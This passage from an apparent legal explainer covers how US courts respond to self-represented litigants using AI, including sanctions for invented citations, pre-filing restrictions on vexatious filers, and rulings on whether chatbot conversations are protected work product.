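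Dismissal may be the only threat that works on someone who can't pay a fine. But an invented case in the warehouse worker's brief wouldn't show that her employer had treated her lawfully, and dismissing her suit would let the employer escape a claim that might be sound. Most of the judges discussed here didn't go as far as dismissal. Starnella warned Hanson and Baldyga that she would recommend it if they continued, which at least gave them a chance to stop.

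### The argument for leniency

Scott Varholak, Colorado's chief magistrate judge, said on December 2, 2026 that he had not sanctioned any litigant over invented citations in AI-generated filings. "It's a fine line," he said, according to The Denver Focal. He distinguished these litigants from lawyers who do the same thing. People who represent themselves don't have a lawyer's research tools, and he finds it hard to penalise them for trying to make their best case.

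Scudder gave similar reasons in *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, the January 2026 decision that lifted the hold on Jones's lawsuit. About 60% of the Seventh Circuit's recent cases involve at least one party without a lawyer. Scudder wrote that these litigants "do their best with the resources available to them", and that the judges had learned to decide such cases without dwelling on honest misstatements. The judges usually move past a misstatement unless the litigant seems to have known it was false or intended to mislead. He added that the judges might have reacted quite differently to a lawyer.

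Scudder spared Jones partly because the court had given people without lawyers no earlier guidance on AI. But he warned in the opinion that the court would not accept misrepresentations that a litigant knows about or reasonably should know about, so later litigants will find it harder to plead ignorance.

Kendall, whose court is in the Seventh Circuit, fined Allen seven weeks after Scudder's opinion but did not mention that opinion in her reasons for the fine. She quoted another trial judge's view that carelessness, good faith and ignorance are no excuse. The two rulings are compatible, since Allen had a record of misconduct and Jones's invented quotations did not affect his appeal. Still, a litigant in Chicago could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from them about what happens after a first mistake.

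Varholak's point about research tools applies better to a litigant who has misread a real case than to one who cites an invented case, because litigants can check on free websites whether a case exists. Starnella, who sits in the same court, also told Hanson and Baldyga that public libraries and the Colorado Supreme Court's library may offer Westlaw or similar databases.

### What checking costs everyone else

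Starnella wrote that she had to try to find each authority "on every conceivable legal research platform". She then wrote an eight-page order asking for an explanation and a 13-page ruling on the answer. None of this work brought the mortgage dispute closer to a decision, and she pointed out that it made people in other cases wait longer.

The best estimate of what fake citations cost an opponent is probably the one behind Brownfield's fine, about two hours of a lawyer's time for eight bad citations. Defence lawyers give higher figures for AI-assisted lawsuits as a whole. Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, told Strom that they cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. She blamed larger settlement demands, numerous motions and fights over discovery, so fake citations can't account for all of the extra cost.

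Two hours is not a ruinous expense for a school district, but a litigant can generate eight more citations in a few seconds, which is the main reason to punish some mistakes. For a first offence, an order that lists the false citations and explains how to look cases up seems better than a fine. It takes the court little work beyond the checking it has already done, and a litigant who cites false cases again can't claim ignorance. Kimmel, Obi and Zheng all carried on after a warning or a reprieve, but successful warnings are much harder to see, because a litigant who heeds one gives the judge no reason to write another order.

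### How often it happens

Most published figures come from the worldwide database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the US cases in the database as of October 9, 2025. She found 160 involving people without lawyers and analysed 114 involving lawyers, so people without lawyers made up about 58% of the two groups combined.

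Her main findings concern only the lawyers, so they don't describe people who represent themselves. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, and 56% of the cases involved the plaintiff's side. ChatGPT featured in about half of the 34 cases that named a tool. The 58% is more relevant here, since pro se cases were only about a sixth of non-prisoner civil filings in federal court that year. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts and other kinds of case.

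By April 2026 Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide, about 800 of them in US courts, and he said the rate was still rising, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. The US total had therefore nearly tripled in six months, with close to 90 new cases a month, although some may be older decisions that he found late. Strom reported 52 decisions in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. If pro se litigants still accounted for about 58% of the US total, their cases alone would come to roughly 52 a month, which matches Strom's February 2026 figure.

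Fines were rare. As of March 2026, the database listed at least 24 self-represented litigants in the US who had received monetary penalties since mid-2023, more than half of them since December. On the same 58% assumption, that is roughly one in twenty of the pro se cases. Varholak's reluctance to fine people is therefore fairly typical, at least among judges who have written about the problem. Charlotin told Strom that invented citations are often only one factor in a sanction, and that many of the litigants are "also vexatious", meaning they abuse the courts in other ways too. Zheng fits that description, but Brownfield doesn't.

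The fall in cases that Charlotin described in November 2026 is harder to check, because Henderson gives no numbers for it. The count was still climbing in April, so both reports can be right only if the monthly figure peaked later in the year and then dropped. Rulings also lag behind filings. For example, Hanson and Baldyga sued in July 2025, and Starnella ruled on their citations at the end of November.

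Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models, which is plausible. Newer chatbots can search the web for a case before citing it, and years of news coverage must have reached some litigants. If the number of people suing without lawyers has kept growing, the share who get caught has fallen faster than the number caught. But fewer cases would also enter the database if judges stopped writing about an error that had become routine, or if chatbots now misdescribe real cases more often than they invent fake ones, since those mistakes are harder to spot. Testing these explanations would require looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs from each year.

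## Restricting people who file too much

Warnings and fines may not stop someone who files papers faster than a judge can rule on them. Judges can then limit that person's filings or tell court staff to disregard them. In its coverage of Shah and Levy's study, The Decoder described judges as resorting to "drastic measures" and gave as its main example a Minnesota judge's order to shred a man's papers.

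### The shredding order

Donald Sauve, 69, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. According to The Decoder, which drew on a New York Times report, his first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later, Sauve filed a typed complaint made with ChatGPT and Claude. He added 50 other filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. The chatbots made his case longer and neater, but that couldn't give a federal court jurisdiction over the dispute.

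The court had to read and docket all of this. In September 2025, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, who has called the rise in such lawsuits an existential threat, dismissed the second case in a 14-page ruling. He also ordered that future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice".

The Decoder describes the order as applying to any future filings. Read literally, that would include a notice of appeal from the dismissal, which Sauve had a right to file. Schiltz more likely meant further papers in the case he had just closed. In another case that year, *Miller v. Macone*, he enforced a restriction that expressly allowed the plaintiff to file one notice of appeal.

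The Decoder names no statute or rule behind the order. Its most likely basis is the court's inherent power to manage its own cases. In *In re Tyler* (1988), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, held that this power allows reasonable restrictions on people who abuse the judicial process. Minnesota's federal judges regularly cite that decision when they impose such restrictions.

The Decoder explains the shredding by quoting Schiltz's remark that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a claim. The remark better explains the dismissal, since a judge can decline to search papers without destroying them.

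If the order only stopped Sauve from adding papers to the closed case, it was milder than it sounds, because he could still appeal or start another lawsuit. The lack of notice is worrying, though. A litigant has 28 days to ask a judge to correct a final judgment, and if Sauve had sent a sound request in that time, nobody would have read it and he would not have known. Mailing his papers back to him would have cost the court little and avoided that problem.

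The order does not seem to have discouraged him. Sauve, who was living in his car, told the Times he planned to use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning fit for the Supreme Court.

### Milder limits

A judge who wants shorter filings can start by setting a page limit. Most courts already limit the length of briefs, and Judge Kendall in Chicago struck Ifeoma Obi's motion partly because it was too long. Complaints usually have no limit unless the judge sets one. But a page limit doesn't limit the number of filings. Sauve could have split his "Case Law Synthesis" into ten short documents, and the clerk would have had to enter each one separately.

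A judge can limit the number of motions by barring a litigant from filing a new one until the court has decided the pending one. This could hurt someone with an urgent problem. If the warehouse worker had a motion pending when she learned that her employer was about to delete her supervisor's emails, she would need to ask the court for help at once. A sensible order would therefore make an exception for emergencies.

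The court can also stop a litigant from filing electronically. Under Rule 5, people without lawyers can file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it, so judges have wide freedom to withdraw permission. The litigant then has to print papers and mail or deliver them, which slows down someone who can produce a new motion every hour. But the clerk's staff must then scan the paper filings, and the restriction is hardest on people who are disabled or live far from a courthouse.

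Some limits apply only to certain kinds of filing. In a November 2025 notice in a detention case, reproduced by Habeas Dockets (2025), the federal court in Minnesota warned that filings citing invented authorities because of a filer's obvious use of AI "may be rejected and not considered". Rejecting a filing is less work for the court than imposing a fine, because there is no show-cause order to issue or money to collect, though staff still have to check the citations first.

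Schiltz's restriction in Miller went much further. Without the court's permission, Andrew Miller could file only a single notice of appeal. When he asked Schiltz to lift the restriction in May 2025, his latest packet included a motion to reveal "All Public Satanic Allegiances" and the motion that gave The Volokh Conspiracy's *Emergency Motion to Halt Unjust Wars, Defund Global Conflict* (2025) its title. Schiltz refused, because the frivolous filings showed no sign of slowing, and did not mention AI.

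Miller's appeals did not produce a useful ruling on such limits. Justia's docket for *Andrew Miller v. Molly Macone, et al* (2025) shows that the Eighth Circuit asked him in July to explain why it should not dismiss two appeals for unpaid fees, and closed them on August 1.

### The test for a pre-filing order

A pre-filing order applies to future lawsuits as well as the present one. The judge reads each proposed paper before the clerk opens a case or the defendant has to respond. Courts often call a person under such an order a vexatious litigant, and Minnesota's federal court keeps a "restricted filers list".

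To restrict frequent filers, judges rely on their inherent power and on the All Writs Act, 28 U.S.C. 1651(a), which lets federal courts issue orders they need to protect their jurisdiction. *Hokanson v. Juarez* (2025), a ruling on a request for a pre-filing order, cites the Ninth Circuit's *Molski v. Evergreen Dynasty Corp.* (2007) for both sources of authority.

The Ninth Circuit set out the usual four-step test for restricting a person's filings in *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990). First, the judge must give the person notice and a chance to object. Second, the judge must build an adequate record for an appeals court to review, normally by listing the cases and motions that justify the order. Third, the judge must find that the filings are frivolous or harassing. A large number of filings is not enough, since someone might have many real grievances. Fourth, the judge must fit the restriction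 closely to the abuse. A judge might require someone who keeps suing a former landlord to get permission before suing the landlord again, but that history alone would not justify restricting a claim against an employer.

The Ninth Circuit has set aside orders that did not follow these steps. In *De Long*, the judge had issued the order without notice or adequate findings, and its terms were too broad. In *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (2014), the court vacated an order partly because the plaintiffs had brought only two federal cases. It also told judges to consider whether lighter penalties would work. In *Molski*, it upheld an order against a man who had brought about 400 disability-access suits, which covered only claims of that type in one federal district.

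Other circuits ask similar questions but weigh them differently. The Second Circuit's *Safir v. United States Lines* (1986) lists five considerations, including whether the person has a lawyer, whether they honestly expect to win, and whether other penalties would protect the court. The Tenth Circuit requires the order to explain how the litigant can get permission to file. The Eleventh Circuit gives judges the most freedom. In *Martin-Trigona v. Shaw* (1993), it recognised only one firm limit, that a judge can't shut a person out of court completely.

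The Eighth Circuit's Tyler decision also gives trial judges considerable discretion. It upheld an order that limited a frequent litigant to one lawsuit a month. Paul Magnuson, a federal judge in Minnesota who later dismissed Matthew Guertin's complaint, used that discretion in *Glover v. Hochschild* in July 2023 to restrict Wilbert Glover without first warning him. Glover had sued Discover Card for $10 million, alleging racial discrimination in a credit decision. Judges had already found several of his similar claims baseless, and he had filed this suit two days after one of those rulings.

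Magnuson acknowledged that courts usually warn a litigant first, but thought a warning unnecessary after so many near-identical suits. He cited a 2021 order in which Schiltz had also skipped the warning. The Ninth Circuit would probably have reversed a restriction imposed without notice.

Magnuson also accepted that Glover might not be acting maliciously, although the passage he quoted from Tyler is about people who sue for "obviously malicious reasons". He reasoned that Glover lacked a good-faith basis because repeated dismissals had not stopped him. The same reasoning would apply to a sincere litigant whose chatbot keeps telling him he has a case, so an honest mistake may not protect him once he has ignored enough rulings.

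Two years later another Minnesota judge, John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court, issued a narrower order in *Rued et al v. Hudson et al*. Joseph, Scott and Leah Rued had brought several suits attacking a state court's decision to give a child's mother sole custody. Federal trial courts can't hear appeals of state court judgments, so Tunheim dismissed this suit in March 2025. He barred the three from filing new suits or papers about the custody dispute unless they hired a lawyer or got a judge's written approval.

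One of the defendants had asked for the restriction four months earlier, so the Rueds had time to oppose it. She also asked for money, which Tunheim refused for the time being. To keep the Rueds from getting around the order, he extended it to any suit they might bring in the child's name.

The Eighth Circuit affirmed the judgment 29 days later, along with judgments in two related cases. It gave no reasons in its order, which appears in a filing published by the U.S. Supreme Court (2026). The restriction remains in place, but other judges can learn little from the order about how much they can restrict filings.

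### Seventy-one lawsuits in Alaska

Tamisha Lewis-Junge filed 63 lawsuits in Alaska's federal court between September 9 and November 14, 2025, or nearly one a day. The filing fees, at $405 per lawsuit, would have totaled $25,515, but she asked the court to waive them. Judge Ralph Beistline screened the lawsuits together in *Lewis-Junge v. Office of Children Services* (2025). The complaints named more than 70 defendants, including NASA, the Pentagon, her father and a Foot Locker employee. They repeatedly alleged kidnapping and harassment using hypnosis, nanotechnology and faked audio.

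Beistline dismissed 60 of the suits with prejudice and let her rewrite the other three. He also ordered the court to accept no further filings in the 60 closed cases. Schiltz's order would do roughly the same if it covered only Sauve's closed case. Deciding all 63 cases in one order avoided much repetition, but the clerk had already opened a file for each case and the court had issued standing orders in all of them.

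She filed four more suits between February and April 2026, and over 60 motions to reopen closed cases between June 26 and July 22, according to Alaska News' *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits* (2026), which calls her Lewis. The court denied all the motions in August. Many of them presumably concerned the cases Beistline had closed to further filings, so the court apparently still had to rule on them despite his instruction.

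Her last four suits brought the total to 71. Two of her suits challenged Beistline's decisions, and he stepped aside from the first. Judge Sharon Gleason took over the four new cases, dismissed them with prejudice on August 28, and proposed a pre-filing order.

Gleason followed the Ninth Circuit's steps. She gave Lewis 30 days to explain why the court should not declare her vexatious, and noted that it did not have to hold a hearing. She set out the history of the cases, giving an appeals court a record to check. She found the filings frivolous and harassing because they kept targeting people and entities Lewis could not sue under the civil rights law she had chosen. For example, Lewis had named the Air Force in more than 45 cases, though federal agencies are generally immune from such claims.

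The proposed terms are the part most open to challenge because they would require review of every new case, motion or document from Lewis, whatever its subject. The Rueds need permission only for papers about the custody dispute. Gleason could have limited the order to civil rights claims or to defendants the court had already dismissed. But Lewis had sued so many people over such varied events that a narrower order would probably have missed much of what she filed next.

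Narrow orders can fail. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, a judge in Minnesota's federal district court found in 2025 that two limited restrictions on Michael Fiorito "have proven inadequate" to stop his misconduct.

Lewis's deadline to respond passed in late September. Alaska News's October 11 report on the case mentioned neither a response nor a final order, so based on that report, the restriction was still only a proposal.

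It also did not mention any use of AI by Lewis. The complaints Beistline described were disorganised and gave few dates or names, whereas AI-assisted ones are often tidy. Her case shows how many lawsuits one person can start without paying, but it should not be counted as an example of AI-assisted filing.

In November 2026, a Florida state appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing in his case without an attorney. He had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them generated with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Because he had legal training, his case is of limited use in deciding how to treat a layperson.

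### Access to the courts and the clerk's duty

The most serious objection to these orders is that people have a right to go to court. Judges usually reply that nobody has a constitutional right to bring a frivolous or malicious suit, and both Magnuson and Tunheim quoted appeals decisions saying so. Magnuson, again citing Tyler, added that defendants have a right to be free from harassing and meritless litigation, and that frivolous claims take judges' time away from other people's cases.

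These replies justify dismissing a bad suit more easily than they justify restricting the next one, which nobody has read and which might be good. This is why the requirement to ask permission matters. Gleason wrote that her order "will not block Plaintiff's access to the judicial system", which is a fair description if a judge really does read what Lewis submits, but would not be for an order to shred every future paper from someone.

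A judge can order clerks to hold back a particular person's papers because of what that person has done, despite the clerks' duty to accept papers, because Rule 5 only stops clerks from rejecting papers over their form. The Seventh Circuit went further in *Support Systems International v. Mack* (1995), ordering clerks throughout its region to return a litigant's papers unfiled until he paid his penalties. It made exceptions for criminal cases and for petitions challenging imprisonment.

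A pre-filing order can also make it harder to meet a deadline. Suppose the warehouse worker were under such an order and sent in her complaint on day 85 of the 90 she had to sue. If the judge took two weeks to approve it, her employer could argue that she had filed too late. A well-drafted order would avoid this by treating the date the court received the complaint as the filing date.

### Good claims among bad ones

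In one lawsuit, Lewis alleged "horrible jail conditions" at an Alaska prison. Beistline thought she might have a real claim, so he told her to name the individual officers responsible and state whether she had been awaiting trial or serving a sentence. He also left open two cases about child welfare workers and events at her high school. All three cases ended because she did not file new complaints.

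A judge could easily overlook one plausible grievance among 63 repetitive complaints. A pre-filing order could help the litigant a little, because the judge would read each proposed suit separately before the next one arrived. But a judge who has already rejected 71 suits may not expect much of the 72nd, even if it has merit. Solomon Jones filed motion after motion in Illinois, and the Seventh Circuit still found that he was right about the hold on his case.

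The scope of the order affects how much a litigant stands to lose. Most of Glover's suits were about credit, phones, cars or housing, but three alleged racist language at a county jail. Magnuson's restriction covers every new civil action in Minnesota, so Glover would need permission even for a well-supported claim about a later jail stay. An order limited to discrimination claims against businesses would have addressed the repetitive suits without requiring permission for that claim.

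Courts still have work to do after issuing a pre-filing order. In *Tangwall v. Bankruptcy Trustee Larry Compton*, Judge Gleason of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska declared Donald Tangwall a vexatious litigant in 2018, after he had opposed the request in writing and she had heard oral argument. She was still applying that order in a 2024 decision of the same name, which dealt with two complaints and two motions he had tried to file within three weeks. The people he wanted to sue did not have to answer unless she allowed the filings, but she still had to consider them.

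### Filing somewhere else

Gleason's proposed order would apply only in Alaska's federal court, and Tunheim's applies only in Minnesota's. Lewis has also filed many suits in Alaska's state courts, which Gleason's order would not affect. Anthony Mills sent his one-page complaint to at least 52 federal districts, so a restriction in one district would have blocked less than 2% of the copies.

Federal judges can sometimes restrict filings beyond their own district. In *In re Martin-Trigona* (1984), the Second Circuit largely upheld an order that covered Anthony Martin-Trigona's filings in other federal courts, but it would not extend the same protection to state courts. Because the terms of an order must be narrow, one this broad is hard to justify unless the person has already filed in many places. Mills and Emrit, who both sued across the country, would be better candidates for such an order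 than Lewis.

A court can also transfer a case filed in the wrong district. Lucas Schneider sued in southern Illinois. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Schneider v. Unknown Named Federal Employees* (2025), the Illinois court separated the claims against federal employees there and transferred the rest to Alaska, where the court dismissed them at screening. The Alaska court has separately warned Schneider, in *Schneider v. Augafa*, that his filings could lead to a vexatious litigant order. A transfer puts the case before judges who know the litigant's history, but it means two courts have to handle the case.

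## Deciding whether a litigant's chatbot conversations stay private

Once a case reaches discovery, the other side may ask to see a self-represented litigant's chatbot conversations. Suppose the warehouse worker has discussed her case with ChatGPT for months. Her former employer sends a written request for every prompt she typed and every answer she got. She objects, the employer files a motion to compel, and a magistrate judge has to decide whether she must hand them over.

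The employer has some reason to ask for the conversations, because she might have told ChatGPT that her supervisor never mentioned her complaint when he fired her, and asked whether she could still claim retaliation. They would also show whether she had pasted in the employer's confidential records. But they could just as easily contain her plan for the whole case, including the weak points she hopes nobody will notice.

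### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The worker has no lawyer, so she has no such communications to protect. Littiece Jones, who was suing Delta Air Lines in Michigan without a lawyer, had ChatGPT open during her deposition in January 2026. She cited the privilege when she refused to say whether she was typing into it. According to Charlotin's database of AI discovery rulings, the court held an emergency conference and barred her from using AI or another person to help her answer.

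Work-product protection covers material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit. The Supreme Court established it in Hickman v. Taylor in 1947 to give lawyers some privacy while they prepare a case. Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now applies it to documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative". The worker is a party, so her own preparation can qualify even without a lawyer's involvement.

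The employer can sometimes overcome this protection and get work product by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. The protection also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the employer can still question her under oath about what her supervisor said, even if she has also told ChatGPT.

### Two rulings on the same day

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, a discrimination suit in Michigan, Gilbarco asked for everything about Sohyon Warner's use of AI in the case. It argued that she had given up any protection by typing the material into a public chatbot. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request on February 10, 2026 (Patti, 2026).

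Gilbarco filed its motion on December 23, 2025, eighteen days after discovery closed, and Patti denied this part of it as late. He also found that the material had little or no relevance and that the burden of producing it would be out of proportion to its value. Even if it had been discoverable, he wrote, it was protected as work product, which a person without a lawyer can claim. She would lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Patti wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. Gilbarco's only support for its theory was a Law360 article containing rhetorical questions.

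Patti had also read parts of Warner's deposition and found the amount of questioning about AI excessive. He told the defendants to curb their "preoccupation" with it. In the same order, he denied Warner's request for two of the company's internal investigation reports, which he had read privately and found to be protected too.

In New York that day, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on how he might defend himself, knowing he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this. FBI agents with a search warrant then seized about 31 of the documents from his home.

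Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged, chiefly because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train Claude on users' inputs and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. He suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed the work, since Claude might then have resembled a lawyer's agent. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged.

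Heppner's claim to work-product protection failed because he had acted on his own. His lawyers had not prepared the documents or asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

### Whether the rulings conflict

*Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes Patti as reaching "the opposite conclusion". The results are opposite, but the facts are quite different. Warner was representing herself in a civil case, whereas Heppner was a criminal defendant whose lawyers did not know what to expect from his research until he shared it. Charlotin's database lists Heppner as a pro se litigant, which makes the rulings seem to conflict more than they did.

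The government also got Heppner's documents with a warrant rather than a discovery request. A criminal rule protects documents that a defendant makes for his defence, but only from prosecutors' discovery requests, so Rakoff held that it did not apply. Gilbarco had no warrant and had to rely on the civil discovery rules, which protect a party's own work.

The judges' remarks about privacy conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different protections. Rakoff relied on the privacy policy to reject attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality. Patti was deciding whether Warner had waived work-product protection, and a person can show work product to an outsider without losing that protection.

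They disagree about whom the work-product doctrine is meant to protect. Heppner's lawyers cited Shih v. Petal Card, a 2021 civil case in which a magistrate judge in Rakoff's court protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff rejected that decision because he thinks the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. If another judge applied his reasoning to the warehouse worker, she would have no protection, because she has no lawyer. That result would be hard to reconcile with Rule 26, which covers material prepared "by or for another party."

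### The rulings that followed

Maritza Braswell, the Colorado magistrate judge who finds AI-drafted motions easier to follow, ruled in March 2026 on whether a litigant's chatbot conversations stay private. ACEDS's *AI, Work Product, and the Protective Order Problem* calls her ruling by far the most thorough of the first three from federal courts, and notes that she co-chairs her court's AI committee. In the case, Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer, V2X, for discrimination, and V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using.

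Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, held that Rule 26 can protect a self-represented person's work with AI. Before 1970, some courts protected only what lawyers prepared, and the rule's drafters changed its text to include the parties. Judges have since applied it to the diaries and notebooks of people without lawyers. Braswell thought it would be unfair to hold these litigants to the same standards as everyone else but give them less protection.

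She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and because he had acted apart from his lawyers. A pro se litigant is both party and advocate, so there is no separation between litigant and lawyer. The second distinction is stronger, since Rakoff had also rejected the reasoning of a civil case.

Braswell also doubted that people give up all privacy when a technology company stores their words. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's emails, yet courts have recognised an expectation of privacy in email. She thought the argument for privacy might be stronger for chatbots, because they simulate empathy and companies design them to draw people out.

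But she ordered Morgan to name any AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential information. He had not explained how the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X needed it to find out where its information had gone. Kim summarises the ruling as putting a self-represented person's chatbot use "off limits", which is too broad because Morgan still had to disclose which platforms he had used with that information.

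In April, in Tym v. Cerno, a federal court in New Mexico adopted Braswell's reasoning "at this time and for this case only", according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. The law firm counted at least eight opinions on AI and discovery from federal and state courts in roughly four months. No appeals court had reviewed any of them, so other judges were still free to disagree.

In Assini v. Hayward, a New York state case, the other side subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT prompts rather than seeking them from him. *AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena on work-product grounds in June 2026 but told the defendant that his use of AI "cannot go unfettered".

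Kim wrote that month that courts remained split, which is fair for AI use in general but much less clear for people without lawyers. The judges in Warner, Morgan, Tym and Assini all accepted that work-product protection could cover a self-represented litigant's preparation with AI. Jones's case was about getting help while testifying rather than preparing beforehand.

A ruling from southern Florida on October 21, 2026 makes the protection less automatic. In Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Botach, a defendant tried to withhold all its communications with AI platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that the court refused to protect them as a class. The defendant could still claim protection for particular documents by providing evidence that it had prepared them for litigation. It did not have to show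 that a lawyer had directed the work. The Florida court's view of the law is closer to Braswell's than to Rakoff's, but the court requires more from the person claiming protection.

Expert witnesses get less privacy, because the other side is entitled to examine how they reached their opinions. In May 2026, a Connecticut magistrate judge ordered an environmental group suing Shell to produce the prompts its expert used to prepare her report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the court paused the order while it considered the group's objection. By December, a district judge had held that prompts used to choose documents for an expert to review were part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.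 A self-represented litigant who hires an expert should therefore expect to hand over the expert's prompts, even if the litigant's own stay private.

### Confidential documents

Discovery often gives a litigant her opponent's private material, such as colleagues' personnel files. A protective order limits what she can do with it, and judges have started adding terms about AI. The order in Warner's case dates from October 2025, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

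| Case | What the parties may not put into AI | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Warner (Michigan) | Documents marked confidential | None |
| Morgan (Colorado) | Confidential information | Tools whose contracts bar training on it, limit its disclosure and allow deletion |
| Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals (Kansas) | Any discovery material, even if not confidential | Closed, secure tools |

Morgan would probably breach Braswell's order if he typed a colleague's salary from a confidential file into ChatGPT, because the order covers information as well as whole documents. The Michigan wording refers only to uploading documents, so it might allow a typed summary.

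In the Kansas case, which involved lawyers, the judge accepted that nobody could retrieve material once a company had trained a model on it. That is a good reason to restrict confidential records but a weaker one to restrict papers that contain nothing private, though the judge also cited data-protection law and the security of critical infrastructure.

Morgan and V2X had each proposed wording. Braswell thought Morgan's left too many gaps, and V2X had apparently tailored its wording to its contracts with AI providers. She wrote her own version and required anyone relying on the exception to keep written proof of the contract terms.

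Braswell acknowledged that her order would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap chatbots for confidential material, and that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A large law firm can buy a business account with the right terms, but Morgan probably can't. She therefore warned the parties not to mark too much as confidential. If an employer marked every page confidential, the warehouse worker couldn't use AI on any of them, and the worker would have to ask the judge to remove the markings.

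### Garfinkel's case for some protection

William Garfinkel, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, has been wondering whether conversations with chatbots should be privileged like conversations with lawyers. He told Kim that "you can make a good argument" that they deserve some protection.

The best reason for a privilege is that it lets people speak candidly to someone who can advise them, and a chatbot is the nearest thing to an adviser that many self-represented litigants have. A privilege could also cover conversations that work-product protection misses. If the worker asked ChatGPT about her supervisor's behaviour before she thought of suing, she was probably not preparing for litigation, so work-product protection probably would not apply.

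The main objection appears in Rakoff's opinion, which quotes an article by Ira Robbins. Robbins argues that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who can face discipline and who owes the client duties that a chatbot does not owe its user.

A general privilege could also hurt the people it was meant to help. If the worker's supervisor had asked ChatGPT how to dismiss her without seeming to retaliate, the employer could try to withhold that conversation too. Work-product protection for litigants' own preparation seems the better compromise, because it covers most of what the worker needs to keep private without hiding much of the evidence she may want.

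### What the answers mean in practice

Under Patti's and Braswell's approach, the worker can ask a chatbot to find weaknesses in her case, or rehearse her answers before a hearing, with little fear that the employer will read the exchange. She still has to keep confidential records out of the chatbot and remember which tool she used. Under the Florida approach, she should also keep her preparation separate from other chats, so that she can show what each conversation was for.

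If her judge followed Rakoff's reasoning, she would have to assume that the employer might read all her chats. Deleting them would be risky, because courts can penalize litigants for destroying relevant evidence during a lawsuit. She might stop asking about the weaknesses in her case, even though those are what she most needs advice on.

The approaches also create different amounts of work for judges. Patti's ruling gives defendants the least reason to request chatbot conversations. If the conversations had no protection, defendants would have a reason to request them whenever they suspected AI use, and judges would still have to rule on relevance. The Florida approach could be even slower, because a judge may have to consider months of chats one document at a time.

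Written rulings on whether a litigant's chatbot conversations stay private are still rare. Charlotin's database listed nine by May 2026, and only four involved people suing without lawyers. But magistrate judges settle many discovery disputes by phone, so they have probably decided more of these disputes than the database shows.

One dispute can also produce several rounds of filings. Morgan first accused V2X of withholding an insurance policy to make him accept limits on AI. Braswell struck his motion because he had not followed her procedures, then scheduled a hearing, which she cancelled after the two sides settled that part of the dispute. V2X's motion led to two filings from Morgan, a reply and Braswell's order, making at least seven docket entries in all. The order gave Morgan ten days to name his AI tool, and V2X another ten to say whether it wanted anything more. A standard AI clause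 in the first protective order could have prevented much of this.

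## Sharing out the work: magistrate judges, staff and AI in chambers

Most of the rulings on chatbot conversations came from magistrate judges, who also handle many other motions in pro se cases. When its caseload grows, a district court can refer more work to magistrate judges, rely more on staff attorneys, or change how the clerk assigns cases, but it can't appoint more district judges. Some judges have started using AI themselves.

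### What a magistrate judge can decide

A district judge can refer a motion to a magistrate judge without the parties' consent. Under 28 U.S.C. 636(b), the magistrate judge rules on routine motions, and the district judge overturns a ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. On a motion that could end the case, the magistrate judge makes a recommendation instead. The losing side then has 14 days to object, and the district judge must review afresh anything the objection covers.

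A recommendation can therefore take more of the court's time than it saves, because two judges may read the same papers. Chatbots make this more likely because they can draft an objection in a minute. Scott Varholak, Colorado's chief magistrate judge, has noticed litigants objecting even to routine rulings.

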